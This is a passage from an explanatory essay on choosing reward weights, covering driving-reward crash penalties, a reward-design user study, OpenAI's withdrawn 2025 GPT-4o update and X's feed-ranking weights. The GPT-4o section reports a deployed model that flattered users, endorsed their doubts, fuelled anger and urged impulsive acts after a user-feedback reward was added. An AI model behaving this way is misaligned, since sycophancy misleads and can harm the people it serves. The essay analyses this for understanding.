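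For example, suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 40 points in a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 60 makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, but a car that crashes once every 6 kilometres still does as well as a parked car, because it earns 60 points between crashes and loses 60 in each. This break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. To raise it to 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of a million points, and people don't arrive at a number that large by trying −10, −50 and −100.

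Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for all nine rewards and compared it with the records of human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would, by their estimate, and still break even. Their figure for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but neither point matters much with a gap this large.

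One reason for designers to set a small crash penalty is that an agent that still drives badly may learn from a large one never to move. In the terms used for V*, the kink is at the penalty where driving and parking tie, and that penalty is higher for an agent that drives better. With 10 points per kilometre, the tie is at 60 for a car that crashes every 6 kilometres and at 6,000 for one that crashes every 600. A penalty of 1,000 would keep the first car parked and let the second one drive. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

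Thirteen of the 19 rewards also included terms for how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These terms are harder to weight than real objectives such as fuel use and travel time, where a designer can justify how much of one to trade for the other. Nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake, and a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. One research team reported that its racing car missed the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

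Overlapping terms cause a different problem. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, so its real weight is larger than the weight on either term. Knox and colleagues suggest stating the whole reward in money. That would give every term the same unit, but someone would still have to decide how much money an injury is worth.

These reward calculations don't establish that the trained cars crashed because of the weights. Knox and colleagues point out that most of the papers they examined that used this kind of shaped reward didn't compare their trained agents by total reward. Without those totals, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because the reward penalized crashes too little or because the agent had learned badly.

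### Thirty designers and four numbers

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a task with a known right answer. An agent has 200 steps in a small grid and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step.

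Each participant chose four numbers, the agent's reward per step when it was only hungry, only thirsty, both or neither. The total reward is therefore a weighted sum of four objectives, the time spent in each condition, except that the weights may be negative. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. Most were students with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them at doctoral level. They had an hour and received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

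A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right optimal policy, but only 47% still did when food and water were in opposite corners.

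One participant submitted −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. To see why this fails, suppose that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink, which is the true average, and ignore discounting. In the grid this participant used, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water:

| Distance to food | Walk to food | Eat | Walk back | Average per step | Staying at the water |
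|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 × 0.5 | 7 × 1 | 3 × −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 9 steps | 9 × 0.5 | 1 × 1 | 9 × −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

The agent goes to eat when food is nearby, but when food is far away, it earns more reward by drinking forever and staying hungry. Booth and colleagues solved the full random version of the task and found the same failure.

In each layout, the optimal value has a kink as the weight on being hungry but not thirsty varies. In the simplified version, staying at the water and leaving to look for food are equally good at a weight of 0.685 when the food is near and 0.055 when it is far. A designer who tries 0.5 with the food near sees the agent behave perfectly, with no sign that the same weight will make it go hungry when the food is far. The participant had even remarked during the session that a positive reward for this condition would make the agent collect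 points at the water instead of looking for food.

Most participants (83%) at some point ranked the four conditions from worst to best and picked numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. A ranking can reflect how bad it is to be hungry on one step, but not how many such steps the agent can accumulate, which changes with the layout. The UK government's guidance on decision analysis forbids a similar practice, setting weights by importance alone, for a similar reason.

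Booth and colleagues did not ask participants to reset their weights for a new layout, so the study doesn't measure how well designers adjust to a change of range. It also covers a single task and gave participants an hour, which is less than most designers would spend. However, real tasks seldom have only four weights and a goal that everyone agrees on.

### Weights that suit one learner

Trial and error also adapts the weights to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, each defined by four numbers, and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then repeated this with other training settings. The rank correlation would be 1 if the ranking stayed the same, but it was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

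The first figure would probably be below 1 even with perfect training, because changing the discount factor changes which policy is optimal for a given set of weights. The second is more informative because the learning rate affects only how the agent learns. The optimal policies were therefore the same in both cases, yet the rankings barely agreed. In a smaller test on 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The proofs about V* concern the best achievable policy, so they are a poor guide to which weights will work for a designer whose agent learns a policy far from the best one.

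The evidence that the participants themselves overfitted their rewards is weaker. Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 eligible participants had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, an average of 4 steps per 200-step run. Averages over ten agents can differ by more than that by chance. One reward averaged 232,055 over ten agents with the DDQN algorithm, but after training 30 more agents, the researchers put the average between about 95,000 and 183,000. They also tested everyone's rewards with standard algorithms instead of the ones participants had chosen, so the result doesn't show that participants had fitted their rewards to their own algorithm.

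### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a deployed model's behaviour changed after the company changed its rewards. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

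The account confirms that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the relative weights of these signals affect the result. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data.

OpenAI infers that the sycophancy arose because the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which it believes had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It gives no weights, doesn't explain what the primary signal measured, and doesn't report training a version of the model without the new reward.

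The explanation is plausible, because a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one whose weight hasn't changed. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1, the frank reply has the higher total until the weight on user feedback reaches 1, after which the flattering reply does.

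Normalisation could add to the effect. Some training methods, such as GRPO, divide the total reward by its standard deviation. If the main reward and the new one are uncorrelated and have the same variance and weight, adding the new one raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41, so each point of main reward counts for 29% less. OpenAI doesn't describe how it combines or normalises its signals, so we don't know whether either mechanism contributed.

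According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. A kink could produce that pattern. Suppose the delivery robot runs at w = 0.55 and two engineers each propose a change that raises w by 0.05. Either change alone gives 0.60, where the robot still uses Balanced, so both pass their tests. Together they give 0.65, the robot switches to Fast, and comfort falls from 6 to 1. But gradual drift would fit OpenAI's account just as well, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and each change could have made the model slightly more agreeable without anyone measuring it.

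The tests that OpenAI did run were partly circular. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the model, and the measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should get good feedback whether or not its answers are good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call".

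Most of the remedies OpenAI promised concern testing and approval, such as testing for sycophancy before release and letting behaviour problems block a launch. None limits the weight on user feedback. To measure that weight's effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the model at several weights, with everything else unchanged, and measure sycophancy each time. The controlled experiments on simulated agents made this kind of comparison, but OpenAI has published nothing similar for GPT-4o.

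### The weights behind X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights but not their effects. The company first released ranking code in 2023. In August 2026 it released a much larger version that includes the weights on different signals, according to a Slashdot report on a TechCrunch interview with Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product.

For each post that might appear in someone's feed, a model predicts how likely that person is to react in various ways. The ranking code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

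score of a post = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

For a fixed set of predictions, the highest score among the candidate posts is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, so it has the same shape as V*, with a kink wherever two posts tie for first place. The comparison applies only to a single choice of post, because the formula leaves out how today's feed affects what people read and write tomorrow.

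*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the two terms are 0.025 and −0.023, which almost cancel.

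According to the code, the weights partly compensate for how common each action is. They therefore don't show how much X values each action, just as the weight on the robot's parcels couldn't be interpreted without knowing the unit. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update* lists −58.8 for muting an author and −31.2 for blocking one, although blocking is the stronger objection.

The order of the feed also depends on adjustments the code makes to the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the account, so the post needs a sum a third higher to tie with an original post from an account they do follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the code maps the score to a narrow range just above zero, and the final score is then no longer linear in the weights.

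### What happened when X's weights moved

In July 2026 X changed its code to favour posts by mutuals, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, wrote that this would help people see more from the profiles they follow. The August code is narrower than that description. It raises only the weight on a predicted reply, from 5 to 20, and only for original posts by mutuals.

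Suppose one friend posts a holiday photo, which you have a 30% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. Another posts a question, which you have a 4% chance of liking and a 2% chance of replying to. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.175 and the question 0.12 with the old reply weight. With the new weight, they score 0.25 and 0.42, so the question moves ahead. The question ranks above the photo whenever the reply weight is greater than about 8.7.

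This follows from arithmetic and would hold for any weighted sum. A mutual's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing from the change. Only measurements of real feeds could show whether people saw more of their friends' posts or answered them more often.

Mick, an outsider who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, has followed the weights since then. The August column below combines Mick's figure for "not interested" with the others from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*:

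| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | Early December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | +42% |
| Reply to a mutual's original post | 20 | 20 | none |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | none |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | +29% in size |
| Report | −234 | −234 | none |

Mick emphasises that the penalty for "not interested" has grown, with one now offsetting 78.7 likes, up from 75 a week earlier. Relative to likes, however, the penalty has fallen since August, because the weight on likes has grown faster. In August it offset 86.4 likes, if the two August figures come from the same version of the code. Relative to replies to mutuals, the penalty has grown from 2.2 replies to 2.8. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so a change in one weight means little unless it is compared with another.

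The penalty for "not interested" changed in four steps of 10%, 10%, about 1.5% and 5%. Such round percentages suggest that somebody at X adjusts the number a little, looks at the result and adjusts it again, much as the driving researchers did. This is a guess, because Mick quotes no reasons from X for the steps.

We can't learn the effect of the latest step by comparing feeds before and after it, because the same release changed 211 files. One of the other changes concerns labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's score, which amounts to setting their weight to zero for that post, a far bigger change than 5% on "not interested". Mick could confirm only that the system now looks up the labels. He thinks the last switch is on, but it isn't in the public code, so he couldn't check.

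Comparisons over several years are harder still. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A reply therefore had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023, compared with ten times in August 2026. This drop doesn't show that replies now matter less to what people see, because the predictions come from a different model and X may have rescaled the weights to suit it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics confused the units in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, where it equated a reply with 27 retweets. It also stated that a retweet counted as much as two likes, so the right figure is 13.5 retweets.

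### Who sets the weights of a feed

X chooses the weights, and users can influence only the predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in 2023, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. It also says that more explicit controls would be far better and that platforms change their weights often. X had already updated the file listing its weights once before the analysis appeared.

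Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted in NYU's analysis, thought Twitter's emphasis on replies was "very similar" to a formula that Facebook had used. Facebook's users now have somewhat more direct control. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. These buttons don't change the rate at which the formula trades one kind of reaction against another.

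People's behaviour in a feed may also be a poor record of what they want from it. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that the posts X showed people did not match their stated personal values. The mismatch grew as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour. We would expect this if the objectives themselves were wrong. When every term in the sum is a predicted reaction, better predictions bring the feed closer to the posts people react to most. If those aren't the posts they value, there may be no choice of weights on the same reactions that fixes the mismatch. But the weights could also be at fault, since the formula favours replies and people may reply most to what annoys them. To separate the two explanations, X would have to give comparable groups of users feeds that differ in a single weight and ask them which feed they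 prefer.
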